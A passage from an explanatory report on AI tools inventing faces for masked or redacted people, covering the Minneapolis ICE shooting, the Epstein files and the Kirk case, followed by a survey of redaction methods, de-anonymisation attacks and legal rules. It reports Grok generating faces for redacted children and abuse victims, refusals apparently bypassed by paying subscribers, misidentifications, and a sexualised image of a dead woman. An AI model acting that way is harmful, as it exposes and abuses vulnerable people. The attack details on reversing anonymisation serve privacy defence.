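Tuquero (2026) reports in a PolitiFact fact-check, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that X users then uploaded images of the officer and asked Grok to remove his mask, and Grok filled in the hidden part of his face. In one version that circulated, the man held a phone in one hand and pointed with the other. Others showed him with both hands on the phone, or smiling, although the mask had hidden his mouth. Tuquero could not establish which accounts had posted the first fakes. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reports that some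 of the fakes on TikTok and Instagram came from unknown AI tools.

People used the pictures to try to identify the man. One Facebook post asked readers to help identify him and to call the Minneapolis police. A post on X with one of the fakes had more than a million views. When Gizmodo asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about one of them, it answered that the image was probably a real photograph. Gemini can detect an invisible watermark that Google's own image tools add, but this picture came from another company's tool.

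NPR reported that by late that evening, the name "Steve Grove" was circulating with the invented face. Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) quotes a Facebook post from the day of the shooting that gave a telephone number and told readers to demand Grove's prosecution.

At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. One, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He woke on 8 January to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations, and also faced threats, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2026). He said he had spent the previous day at his shop or at home, had never worked for ICE and had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

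The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper. An X account that covers crime in the city told its 155,000 followers that Grove and the newspaper shared responsibility for the shooting. According to NPR, the paper replied that the officer had "no known affiliation" with it and complained of a coordinated disinformation campaign.

The Star Tribune, NPR and others soon identified the officer as Jonathan Ross. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, refused to confirm the name. But its secretary, Kristi Noem, and Vice President JD Vance had both said publicly that a car had dragged the same officer in June 2025. Tuquero found that Vance's details matched a federal court filing that named Ross. Matching a single unusual fact to a court record in this way can re-identify someone without a picture.

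The name that spread with Grok's picture was therefore wrong. Neither NPR nor Tuquero reports comparing any of the invented faces with Ross's. Grok filled in only the part of the face that the mask covered, so the uncovered part could be accurate. Any likeness in the covered part would have been luck, and nobody could have known in advance which version to trust.

### The photographs in the Epstein files

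Three weeks later, the Justice Department published the January release of the Epstein files, and X users started asking Grok to uncover the hidden faces of women and children in the photographs.

The investigative group Bellingcat documented these requests in *Epstein Files: X Users Are Asking Grok to 'Unblur' Photos of Children* (10 February 2026). Bellingcat reviewed 31 requests made between 30 January and 5 February, and Grok generated an image in response to 27 of them (87%), according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026).

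Landymore reports in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files* that a simple search of X turned up at least 20 photographs that users had tried to unredact. Many showed children and young women with black boxes over their faces and their bodies still visible. One user asked Grok to unblur and identify a child in Epstein's arms. Bellingcat found some of the results "believable" and others "comically bad".

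Accounts of the four unsuccessful requests differ. CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026), based on an interview with Bellingcat's research director, Giancarlo Fiorella, seems to say that Grok did not respond to one, refused one for legal and ethical reasons, and refused two because the users weren't paying subscribers. Landymore instead describes one reply that the faces were hidden as standard practice and another that Grok couldn't deblur images. If CP24's version is right, a subscription would have been enough to get past two of the refusals.

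Bellingcat then contacted X, which did not reply, but Grok's behaviour changed. It did not respond to 14 of 16 further requests and answered others with different images. When asked about the change, it replied that the department had redacted the identities of minors for privacy. The timing suggests that X tightened the rules because of Bellingcat's questions, though X has not confirmed this. The change shows that a provider can stop most such requests.

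The word "unblur" is misleading for these pictures because a black box leaves nothing of the face in the file for Grok to recover. Fiorella told CTV News Channel that Grok "has no way of knowing what's actually hidden" and guesses from other clues in the image, as CP24 reported. A correct face could only have come from such a guess or from another source, such as an unredacted copy of the same photograph.

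*We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files* (Lee, 2026) describes how the investigative outlet Decoherence Media used face recognition on faces that the department had left visible. About 170 of the people identified had not appeared in earlier reporting. The outlet searched for real faces and verified the names, whereas anyone searching with a face generated by Grok may be looking for a person who doesn't exist.

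### The suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The FBI published security-camera pictures of a "person of interest" the next day. The man wore a cap and sunglasses that hid part of his face, and only one of the six images the FBI eventually released showed him from the front, according to DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025).

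Some people used AI to try to sharpen pictures of the Charlie Kirk shooting suspect that they found too blurry. A sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of the results on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reported that users shared the post more than 1,000 times.

The image included a wristwatch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs, and the American flag on the man's shirt was distorted. DW also noticed a meaningless symbol on the cap and, behind the suspect, a person in black trousers who is not in the original. Another fake changed his white shoelaces to black. Anyone could find these mistakes by comparing the fakes with the FBI's picture, but that picture was too unclear to check the face. The visible mistakes were a sign that the tool had invented other details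 too.

The sheriff's office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced but left it online, explaining that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who runs a centre on policing and AI, told FOX 13 News that the office probably had an obligation to delete it. He expected false tips that would waste the FBI's time. He also thought that people who suspected the right man might not call if he looked different from the popular fake. He made these predictions during the search, and police had a suspect in custody by 12 September.

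Bueermann rejected the comparison of the AI picture to a police sketch. A sketch is based on the memory of a witness who saw the person, and people don't mistake it for a photograph. The AI picture looked like better evidence than the FBI's photograph, even though that photograph was the only evidence it was based on.

One of the enhanced images that CBS News examined showed a man who looked much older than Tyler Robinson, the 22-year-old suspect in custody. After police released Robinson's mugshot, social media users compared it with an AI-altered picture and argued that the FBI had arrested the wrong man. They pointed to differences in the ears, mouth and face shape, according to DW. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* traced the same doubts to a picture that people mistook for an FBI photograph. Unlike in Minneapolis, where people used an invented face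 to accuse the wrong person, here they disputed an arrest because the real suspect didn't match details that a model had made up.

DW's fact-checkers produced a similar sharp portrait with ChatGPT, so the problem was not specific to Grok.

A false detail can mislead people even when everyone knows who is in the picture. Over Labor Day weekend in 2025, social media users who thought President Trump looked ill put grainy photographs of him through AI tools. Gizmodo reported that the "enhancement" gave him a huge lump on his head. It also failed to restore the flag on his hat, a detail that readers could check.

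### When a wrong face does harm

The Facebook users who asked for help finding the Minneapolis officer seem to have believed the pictures, as did the sheriff's office in Utah, even though it should have had more practice than most at judging photographs. Bellingcat's "comically bad" examples are much less likely to send anyone after the wrong person because they are harder to believe. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online. That may partly explain why people believed the pictures, but Sundar was speaking about AI in general, not about restored faces.

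Corrections may not undo the damage. The sheriff's note stayed on one Facebook post, while DW found the same picture several times on X. Asking a chatbot whether the picture is genuine can make matters worse, as Gemini's answer about the Minneapolis fake shows.

A picture usually harms an uninvolved person only if something connects it to them, such as a name or a resemblance. The gun-shop owner, Grove, had the name and, Tuquero writes, resembles the man in the fakes. Grove seems to have thought the likeness poor, since he told a local newspaper that he had "20 inches of hair". For the newspaper publisher, the name alone seems to have been enough.

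In a country of about 340 million people, an invented face will usually resemble somebody. Most lookalikes would never hear about it, because nobody would connect them to the picture. But if a name is attached to the picture, people can single out a few of them and easily reach those who have a public Facebook page.

An invented face can also be dangerous if the viewer has a short list of suspects. For example, an employer might have a blurred photograph of a union meeting and know that it shows one of 12 employees. If a restoration model returns a man with a beard and glasses, and only one of the 12 has both, he will look like the obvious match, even if the model would have drawn the same beard on anyone. With thousands of suspects, many would have a beard and glasses, so the employer could not identify one of them from the picture.

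None of the three news stories is a good test of whether a short list of candidates makes a fake more persuasive. Few ICE officers were at the scene in Minneapolis, but the people sharing the picture had no list of them and accused a man in another state who had never worked for ICE. A short list therefore makes a fake more persuasive only to someone who has the list, such as an employer, a relative or the police. The names that Lee's project published could serve as such a list for the Epstein photographs. Anyone who compares a generated face with 400 known people will find a closest match, even if the woman under the box is not among them.

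An AI-generated face can harm the person in the photograph even if nobody believes it is real. The people hidden in the Epstein files include children and victims of sexual abuse. DW's *AI fakes distort claims on Epstein files* (2026) explains that the law requires the Justice Department to hide information that could identify victims, to protect their privacy and avoid traumatising them again. A user who has Grok put a new face on a victim's body defies that protection. Even if the face is ridiculous, the picture can harm her because the body is still hers and she may recognise the photograph.

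Other images that people make with Grok can also do harm without deceiving anyone. According to Gizmodo, one X user gave Grok a picture of Renee Good dead in her car and told it to put her in a bikini, and it did. Nobody could have taken the result as evidence of anything, but knowing it was fake was no comfort to her family.

A picture can do harm without meeting all of these conditions. One that nobody believes can still be abusive to the person in it, and one without a name can still discredit a correct arrest. But strangers would probably have left the gun-shop owner and the publisher alone if nobody had attached their name to the officer.

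### What the hidden person loses

One can reasonably argue that a fabricated face does not violate the hidden person's privacy. A woman whose face is covered by a black box is no easier to find after Grok draws a stranger's face in its place, and the wrong face may lead people away from her. If ten users get ten different faces, they cannot tell which, if any, is right.

The argument is right that the picture doesn't reveal what was hidden. In Minneapolis, the fakes led people to a gun shop and a newspaper office, not to Ross. Grok may get a hidden woman's skin tone or build right, but it does so from parts of the photograph that anyone could already see.

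It applies less well to a light blur, where a restored face may mix real features with invented ones. DW accepts that a blurred or redacted picture can sometimes retain real information, but says the requests to Grok did not reveal anyone's actual identity. A user who types "unblur" may not know the difference between a blur and a black box, and the chatbot returns a face in both cases.

The request itself can also draw more attention to the hidden person. One X post that asked Grok to unblur the face of a girl with Epstein had over 17.6 million views. Those viewers may not have seen Grok's answer, but the post showed them the redacted photograph, and someone who knew the girl at the time could identify her from a dress, a tattoo or the room. The invented face would have contributed to that identification only by making the post popular.

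An AI-generated unmasked face can harm people who resemble it or share the name attached to it, even if it doesn't reveal who the masked person is. In the Minneapolis case, the gun-shop owner lost his Facebook account over a picture that revealed nothing about Ross. An assessment of these tools that counts only successful identifications would miss this harm.

### Whether the picture or the name did the damage

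The invented face and the false name spread together in Minneapolis, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm Grok caused. Gizmodo suggests that the name may have come from false matches, since people seemed to be putting the fakes through face recognition, or that people may have taken it from the newspaper's publisher.

In the first case, the picture caused the accusation. An invented face can match real strangers in a face search, and face-search websites vary in reliability. According to an Indicator briefing on the project to identify people in the Epstein photographs, one of these sites, FaceCheck, has a much higher rate of false matches than its rival PimEyes. FaceCheck also seems to cover more pictures from social media, where private individuals such as a shop owner are likely to appear. The gun-shop owner's resemblance to the fake is consistent with a false match of this kind.

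But the other explanation, that the name came first, can also account for the resemblance, since people would have looked up men called Steve Grove and settled on one who looked similar. It would also explain how a local publisher's name became attached to a local shooting, which would be a striking coincidence if a face search had produced the name. On this account, Grok's picture made the accusation more convincing but did not start it. The evidence in these reports doesn't establish which explanation is right.

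Reports of the case also differ on the cause of the harassment. NPR wrote that the name was leading to an outpouring of anger. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334*, which relies solely on that NPR article, says the harassment "allegedly" resulted from Grok's output and the false claim together. Someone who read only the database entry could think Grok played a larger role than the article supports.

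People also misidentify each other without any generated picture. After the same shooting, X users shared a real photograph of another woman as Renee Good. One post had more than 600,000 views. PolitiFact found that a university department had published the photograph in 2020 with a different woman's name. In the Kirk case, CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities had named Robinson. By the time Grok corrected itself, the wrong person's name and face were circulating on X. CBS News did not report that an enhanced photograph led to that mistake.

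The Kirk mugshot is better evidence that an invented face can mislead people by itself. Users based their doubts on specific features that came from the AI picture. Without the picture, they would not have had that argument, though people inclined to distrust the FBI might have found another.

### How common such cases are

These reports are not enough to estimate how often people ask for an unmasked face or how often the result harms someone. Bellingcat found 31 requests by searching X, but such a search misses deleted posts and requests made in private conversations with a chatbot. The 31 were not a random sample of all such requests that week. Even if they had been, 27 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 71% to 95%.

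Researchers have produced a better estimate for another kind of abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. A similar sample could show what share of Grok's images are attempts to unmask someone, but finding out how many of those led to an accusation or a threat would take further work.

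The number of entries in the AI Incident Database reflects what journalists covered more than how often people use these tools. The database records all 31 requests in the Epstein case as one incident and the various Minneapolis fakes as another, and each entry is based on a single news report.

Journalists covered these cases because the shootings and the Epstein files were already national news. If an invented face turned a school or workplace against someone, reporters would probably not hear about it, so such cases could be common or very rare. A fake would be persuasive in those settings because the accusers would have only a short list of suspects.

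The selection also makes correct reconstructions harder to find. Fact-checkers examine viral claims that look false, so they would have little reason to write about a restored face that happened to be accurate. Someone who used a restoration model to track down a former partner from a lightly blurred photograph would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The reports therefore can't be used to calculate how often AI gets a face right.

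## Which redaction methods withstand the attacks

Opaque fill is the only common way of hiding part of a picture that leaves no information in the hidden area for an attacker to use. Blur, pixelation and many replacement faces protect people only while attackers lack something they could obtain, such as the blurring code, a list of candidates or examples for training a recogniser. The table gives the strongest known attack on each method, and its last column gives a judgement based on those attacks.

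| Method | What remains | Strongest known attack | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Most of the content, if the blur is light | Reversal with the exact blurring code: 88% of number-plate characters read | Softening a picture, not hiding a person |
| Mosaic of 14 × 14 blocks or finer | Average colour of each block | Trained recogniser: 58% of pictures of 530 celebrities named correctly | None where identity matters |
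| Mosaic of 4 × 4 blocks | 16 colours | Trained classifier: 55% to 84% of digits read | Bystanders at low risk, never text |
| The same mosaic with added noise | 16 inexact colours | Trained classifier: 49% to 81% of digits read | Large photo collections for training AI |
| Opaque fill | Nothing inside the area | Identification from the surroundings or another copy | People in danger, names, numbers |
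| New face generated from the surroundings | Hair, body, pose | Recogniser adapted to replaced faces | Pictures that must look natural |
| New face generated from the original face | Unknown traces of the original | Trained reversal: 8% to 100% of faces matched, depending on the tool | Research data, not people in danger |
| New face that a key can reverse | The original, in scrambled form | Theft or recovery of the key | Evidence that a court may need to see |
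| Deleting text from a PDF | Width of the gap, sometimes letter shifts | Trying names in the gap | Not enough by itself |
| Deletion, fixed placeholder, new layout | The rest of the text | Inference from remaining details | Names and numbers in documents |
| Rewriting the text | Generalised details | AI agents with web search: 2 to 7 of 53 people identified | Interviews and personal accounts |

### Filling the whole area

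anlen and Ivens asked experts how robust blur is. The most consistent advice was to stop using it for people who need protection, and to cover faces, bodies, tattoos, number plates and buildings with solid blocks of colour. The block has to be fully opaque. The marker in some drawing tools is slightly transparent, so raising the contrast can bring back the text beneath it. A rectangle larger than the face is also better than a tight outline, which shows the shape of the head and hair.

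With thousands of pictures, software has to find the faces, and it misses some or only partly covers them. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) compared five programs on street scenes. In one collection, UrbanAnonymizer found 99.1% of the faces but properly protected only about 82%, because it often left more than a fifth of the face showing. The paper's own program protected 97.8%. At that rate, about 22,000 in a million faces would remain exposed. If the misses resembled those in the test, most would be tiny, but about 6,000 would be at least eight pixels in size, which the researchers treat as large enough to identify.

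Mahloujifar and colleagues recommend coarse pixelation, with or without noise, as a compromise between blur and a black box. They measured its protection on digits and number plates, so it is unclear how well a 4 × 4 mosaic hides a face. The closest evidence is discouraging, because mosaics of about 6 × 7 blocks gave no protection against McPherson and colleagues' network.

The added noise was also weak, with a standard deviation of about 10 of the 255 brightness levels, and it lowered a trained classifier's scores by only a few points. Stronger noise would protect better, but not if it changes with every frame of a video. Averaging 25 frames of a still face would cut independent noise to a fifth, for example from about 10 levels to about two.

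### What a perfect box leaves visible

A friend may recognise someone with a covered face by their coat, their dog or the person next to them, and software can match bodies too. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) trained a program to match pictures of whole people. Given a clear picture of someone, it ranked another picture of the same person first 62.4% of the time. The rate fell to 16.9% when a diffusion model had redrawn the people in the pictures being ranked with different clothes. Blur reduced it to 9.4% but degraded picture quality much more.

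Both figures may be too optimistic, because the matching program was trained only on clear pictures and an attacker could train it on altered ones. The redrawn people also kept their pose and build, and Aufschläger's team accepts that acquaintances might still recognise them.

The background of a photo can reveal where someone was. Aufschläger and colleagues had AI agents search 1,525 street photographs for clues other than people and number plates. The agents marked 1,107 items, including 635 vehicle markings and 418 signs or other text. Nobody checked whether they were right, and in a separate test the system found only about a quarter of the area that people had marked as private. The system can suggest things to cover, but it can't replace a careful check of the picture.

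A photograph of a street may reveal its location even when no signs are visible. In an experiment that Aufschläger and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, placed 99% of users' photographs in the right metropolitan area from clues such as architecture and street layout. With web search and a zoom tool, its median error for photographs of people at private homes was 1.09 kilometres. That could be close enough to identify the person pictured if someone already knows where the suspects live, although it doesn't give an address.

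The file can also reveal what was redacted. Many photographs contain a small preview image, and if an editing program doesn't update it, the preview still shows the uncovered face. Metadata may record the time, the camera and the exact location. Exporting only the visible pixels to a new file removes most of this, though somebody should still inspect the result. Exporting doesn't help if there is an uncovered copy on a friend's social media page, which a reverse image search may find from the background alone.

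### Replacement faces

A synthetic face is safest when the program that generates it never receives the original. DeepPrivacy, for example, deletes the face and draws a new one from the surroundings and five points that mark the pose, so the new face can't reveal more about the old one than those inputs do. DeepPrivacy resisted reversal in a test by Todt and colleagues, but in their later study a recogniser adapted to its pictures did better. This is probably because hair, ears and other features outside the replaced area still differ between people.

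anlen and Ivens tried a similar method on footage of a child crying in an ambulance. They masked the face in Photoshop, had its AI tool fill the gap from a short text prompt, then blurred the result. The new face looked like an older man screaming in pain. That hides the child's face, but it changes what the footage documents, and a stand-in may happen to resemble a real person. The blur adds no protection for the child if the tool never used the original face. It only makes the replacement less conspicuous.

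anlen and Ivens also suggest combining several weaker methods, such as noise, heavy compression and a blur that varies over time. The varying blur could help an attacker, because each version gives a different set of averages of the same face, much as moving pixelated text across the grid made it readable. anlen and Ivens also worry that describing such combinations in detail helps attackers. Guo and colleagues instead apply Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything except its key is public. Opaque fill meets that standard, but a combination of blurs that has to be kept secret does not.

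Other programs use the original face to preserve its expression and gaze. *NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) runs a diffusion model backwards to find the noise from which it would generate the photograph. It then computes the face's embedding, reverses its sign, and uses the result to steer the model away from the original person as the model removes the noise. To keep the pose and expression, it starts steering only partway through.

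Kung's team tested NullFace with two ordinary face recognisers, on nearly 5,000 people from each of two photograph collections. The recognisers matched between 0.2% and 0.4% of the anonymised faces to their originals. The settings used in that test also preserved detail around the eyes and mouth, which an attacker could focus on. The main tests did not include an attacker trained to undo the change.

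Reversing the sign suggests a simple attack. If the new face really had the embedding −e, its similarity to any photograph with embedding f would be

cos(−e, f) = −cos(e, f)

The right person would then be the worst match in a collection, and an attacker could search for the least similar face. The attack might fail in practice because generated faces probably don't reach the exact opposite, but a test that looks only for good matches can't rule it out.

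*Seeing Without Exposing* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also tested NullFace. Averaged over three recognisers, NullFace's privacy score was 0.639 and the competing method's was 0.857. These scores aren't comparable with Kung's match rates, and the researchers had an interest in their own method scoring higher.

In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) tested their tool of the same name against a stronger attacker. The tool generates a different face, adds random noise to destroy remaining traces of the original, and then uses a diffusion model to clean up the picture. For each of seven tools, the team trained a reversal model on pairs of original and altered faces. They then measured how often five face recognisers, set to wrongly accept one stranger in 1,000, matched the restored face to the right person.

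The attack's average match rate was 8% against HYDRO, 47% against RiDDLE, 94% against FIVA and 100% against G2Face. Without the noise and clean-up steps, HYDRO's rate was 97%, so these steps provide nearly all its resistance. The 8% was measured at a slightly higher noise level than the one used for the paper's main picture-quality scores. At that lower level, the attack matched 10%.

Rosberg and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the exact picture from before the noise step without knowing the noise. But an attacker needs only enough of the picture to identify the person. These tests also didn't include an attack on HYDRO using a recogniser retrained on its altered faces. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, that kind of attack worked against WDP about half the time, although attempts to reverse WDP almost always failed. HYDRO is the better-tested of the two tools, but it is too early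 to call it irreversible.

The independent comparison by Wei and colleagues includes neither NullFace nor HYDRO. It found that G2Face prevented recognisers from matching a face to the original photograph in at most 27% of cases. In *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models*, by contrast, recognisers accepted about 1% or fewer of G2Face's pictures as matches. As with WDP, the results differ at least partly because the second test compared different photographs of each person.

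### Faces that a key can restore

Sometimes an organisation needs the original face later, for instance if a court wants to examine security footage. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* describes a method for this. It converts the photograph into a list of noise values z, using a process that runs the same way every time. A secret key generates a list r, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry:

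z′ = r ⊙ z

Noise with some of its signs flipped is still ordinary noise, so the diffusion model turns z′ into a normal-looking face. Multiplying by r again restores z, because each sign multiplied by itself is 1.

The developers tried to restore faces with random keys and with keys that had one of their 128 bits wrong. Neither recovered the person, but a wrong key still produces a realistic face, so a key holder who mistypes one character could get a convincing picture of a stranger and no error message. Even with the correct key, two recognisers accepted only about 70% of the restored faces, compared with over 99% of clear photographs, and a third accepted only 39%. G2Face hides the original face inside the new picture without requiring a key, so anyone with the software can recover it.

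Without guessing the key, an attacker who has one original photograph and its altered version could convert both into noise and compare the signs, which would reveal most of r in the area of the face. If the organisation had used the same key for other pictures, the attacker could then try to restore those. Using a new key for every picture would prevent this. But the altered picture still contains the face by design, so the organisation has to protect its key for as long as copies of the picture exist.

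### Names and numbers in documents

The safest way to redact a PDF is to replace the name in the source document with a placeholder such as "[NAME]", let the program lay out the page again, and export a new PDF. The placeholder has the same width whatever the name was, and the new layout removes letter shifts and line breaks that depended on the name. Pasting a placeholder into the old layout isn't enough, because a reader can still work out the name's width. If a 40-point placeholder leaves 30 points of white space, the name was 70 points wide.

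Flattening the page into an image removes text hidden under boxes and most of the tiny letter shifts, but it preserves the width of the gap. At 300 dots per inch, a 70-point gap is about 292 pixels wide, and an attacker who measures it to the nearest pixel can reject names whose widths differ from it by more than about a quarter of a point. Bland and colleagues found that this is still precise enough to eliminate most names. Flattening should therefore come after the new layout.

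A flattened page can't be searched or read aloud by a screen reader. Running text recognition on the redacted image solves both problems. Reusing a text layer made before the redaction would restore the redacted name.

Placeholders such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" make a court judgment much easier to follow, but they also link everything it says about each person, which helps anyone trying to identify that person. Using "[NAME]" for everyone avoids this but may make the document unintelligible.

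Before publication, someone should search the finished file for the deleted words, paste all its text into a plain text editor, and look through its comments, attachments, previews and properties. A stricter check is to make a copy of the original with a different name in it, redact both versions in the same way and compare the results. The two files should be identical apart from timestamps and similar details, because any other difference depends on the redacted name.

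### Rewriting identifying details

A placeholder doesn't help if the next sentence says that the speaker is the only heart surgeon in a small town. Rewriting can turn this into "a doctor in a rural area", which fits many more people. AURA, a method by Li and colleagues, automates this rewriting. A model with web search lists the details that could identify the speaker. A language model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details or reaches a set limit. AURA compares this rewrite with the original to find the passages that had to change. It then generates several replacements for those passages and picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties by how much useful information each version keeps.

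The version that lost about a quarter of the information used a Qwen model that organisations can run on their own computers, so they do not have to send a confidential interview to an AI company. In the experiments, however, another model with web search chose which details to hide, and its search queries could disclose facts that the interviewee wants kept private.

### What protection costs

Hiding faces in training pictures only slightly reduces the performance of AI models. Mahloujifar and colleagues hid the faces in different ways and tested the resulting models on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, and on a pose test, which measures how well a model maps the surface of people's bodies.

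| Faces in the training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pose score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.85 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98 | 61.7 |
| One average colour | 75.36 | 61.2 |
| 4 × 4 mosaic with noise | 75.33 | 61.4 |
| Blacked out | 75.09 | 61.0 |

On ImageNet, black boxes did slightly better than blur, so these results are no reason to prefer blur for object recognition. The small differences between methods may be due to chance. In another test, blurring faces improved a model's recognition of traffic signs by 3.5 points, which is hard to attribute to the blur. Accuracy fell more in pose estimation, presumably because a face helps show which way a person is facing.

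Synthetic faces can lose the information they were meant to preserve. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, CIAGAN was one of only three tools that prevented most matches, but it scored 0.075 out of 1 for keeping facial features in place and 0.291 for preserving apparent ethnicity. None of the twelve tools combined strong privacy with good preservation of everything the researchers measured, from expression to the faint colour changes that show a pulse.

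Todt and colleagues also asked 450 social media users to rate altered portraits. Of the methods that were hard to reverse, only DeepPrivacy received above-average ratings for naturalness. anlen and Ivens worry that viewers may find black squares harsh or distracting, and that covering a face completely may remove the human presence that even a blurred face retains. They would publish a picture only when there is a clear reason and give priority to pictures with real value as evidence, but they don't call for fewer pictures.

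### Not recording the face

In 2024 Human Rights Watch changed how it films people who need anonymity for their safety, according to anlen and Ivens, one of whom works there. Its teams now film people looking away from the camera or behind an object, or film only their shadow, instead of relying on darkness, blur or effects added afterwards. They also leave identifying features, landmarks and locations out of the frame.

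Even opaque fill leaves an unredacted original on somebody's laptop. If the crew never films the face, police have no recording of it to seize and no future model can recover it. The crew still has to disguise the person's voice, build and clothing. The method works only when the crew controls the filming, so it can't help with a bystander's video of an attack.

### Blurred pictures already online

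anlen and Ivens ask whether organisations should reassess pictures they have already published, but leave the question open. The risk is real. Aufschläger and colleagues cite an experiment that found the right identity for 95.9% of blurred celebrity portraits, though a heavier blur or a poorer photograph would lower that figure. A sensible review would begin with people who would be in danger if someone identified them, especially if the blur is light, the material is video or the likely attacker has a short list of suspects.

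An organisation that has published a picture with a blurred face can take it down or replace it with a version that has a black box over the face. Neither step affects copies that other people have saved, so the organisation should also warn the person pictured. It should not republish the original with a stronger blur, because anyone who kept the old version would then have two different sets of pixel averages of the same face. A black box gives them no new information about it, provided the crop is the same as before.

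anlen and Ivens also suggest testing an organisation's own pictures against reconstruction tools. A failed attempt proves little, because general tools do worse than a program trained on the same blur, and uploading the picture gives another company a copy. It would be safer to photograph volunteers, blur the pictures with the same settings and train a recogniser on them offline. If it picks the right volunteer from new blurred pictures more often than chance, the published blur isn't protecting anyone who appears on an attacker's list.

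## Official redaction rules and limits placed on AI tools

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives much the same advice on pictures as the experts whom anlen and Ivens consulted. Its *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?* (2025) warns that blur or pixelation made with simple image editing tools may be reversible. It recommends covering the information with a solid block of colour, then exporting the picture to a format that keeps no layers or edit history, such as PNG or JPEG.

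In the experiments on number plates, an attacker's success depended on the strength of the blur and on what the attacker knew about it, which have little to do with the price of the software. The guidance's phrase "simple image editing tools" could therefore wrongly suggest that blur from a professional program is safe. The guidance also mentions only reversal, although a recogniser can identify people from a mosaic that nobody can reverse.

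### Rules on redacting files

The ICO's *New guidance on disclosing documents to the public* (2025) followed serious data breaches at the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the Ministry of Defence. For a Word document, the guidance suggests replacing the sensitive text in a copy with a marker such as "[redacted]" and then converting that copy to PDF. The marker also hides the width of the removed name, though the ICO doesn't give that as a reason.

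For a file that is already a PDF, one suggested method is to draw black rectangles over the text, convert the pages to bitmap images and convert those back to a PDF. This destroys the text under the boxes but keeps the width of each gap. Two councils following the same guidance could therefore publish the same letter but protect the person named in it to different degrees.

A shorter checklist, UK Government Security's *How to publish information safely*, has staff check pictures for faces that need obscuring and for EXIF data, the metadata that a camera adds to a photograph.

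Under Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing in US federal court may normally include only the last four digits of a Social Security or bank account number, the year of someone's birth and a child's initials. The filer is responsible for the redaction, and the rule doesn't prescribe a method. If a lawyer pixelates the first five digits of a Social Security number and leaves the last four visible, an attacker has to test only 100,000 possibilities instead of a billion.

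The NSA's advice does deal with methods, including text and pictures hidden under shapes, as well as metadata, so it addresses the mistake that exposed thousands of names in court filings. Lawyers still make that mistake. *Dangers of digital redaction in the age of AI* (Gardner, 2026) describes an Australian case in which Timothy Yeates, who was representing himself against Swire Shipping, could read hidden text in Swire's documents. The company's lawyers said the text was legally privileged and asked the court to halt the case permanently because Yeates had read it.

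The US health privacy rule offers two ways to treat patient records as de-identified. One is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including "full face photographs and any comparable images". An organisation using this method must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The rule doesn't specify how much blur makes a face no longer "comparable", so a hospital might think a light blur is enough.

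The other way is for an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small, given other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. An expert can consider what trained recognisers and AI agents can do, whereas the list of 18 identifiers does not change as attacks improve.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about someone is personal data if anybody could identify that person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given factors such as cost, time and available technology. This general test covers face recognisers and AI agents without naming them. Wen and Li's best agents needed only minutes per interview, so time is hardly an obstacle.

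The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to people but not for a recipient who has no means of doing so. By that reasoning, a pixelated photo of a worker's face could be personal data for an employer with photographs of all its staff, even if a stranger could not identify the worker from it. Anyone who puts the pixelated photo online has to assume that the employer will see it.

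The ICO's separate guidance on anonymisation uses a similar test, based on a "motivated intruder". This is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and can use the internet and public records but has no specialist skills. Chatbots with web search have greatly increased what such a person can do, so text that passed this test a few years ago might fail it now.

| Rule or guidance | Blur and pixelation | Letter positions | AI inference |
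|---|---|---|---|
| ICO redaction guidance | Warns that they may be reversible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US federal court Rule 5.2 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NSA advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US health privacy rule, list of identifiers | Unclear for blurred faces | Not mentioned | Matters only if the organisation knows the details identify someone |
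| US health privacy rule, expert's decision | Expert judges the risk | Expert judges the risk | Expert judges the risk |
| EU and UK tests of identifiability | Covered if likely to identify someone | Covered if likely to identify someone | Covered if likely to identify someone |

The general tests cover every attack but don't include the steps a clerk should take to redact a file. The practical instructions are easier to follow, but a clerk who follows them could still leave the width of a redacted name in the file.

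### Automated redaction in government

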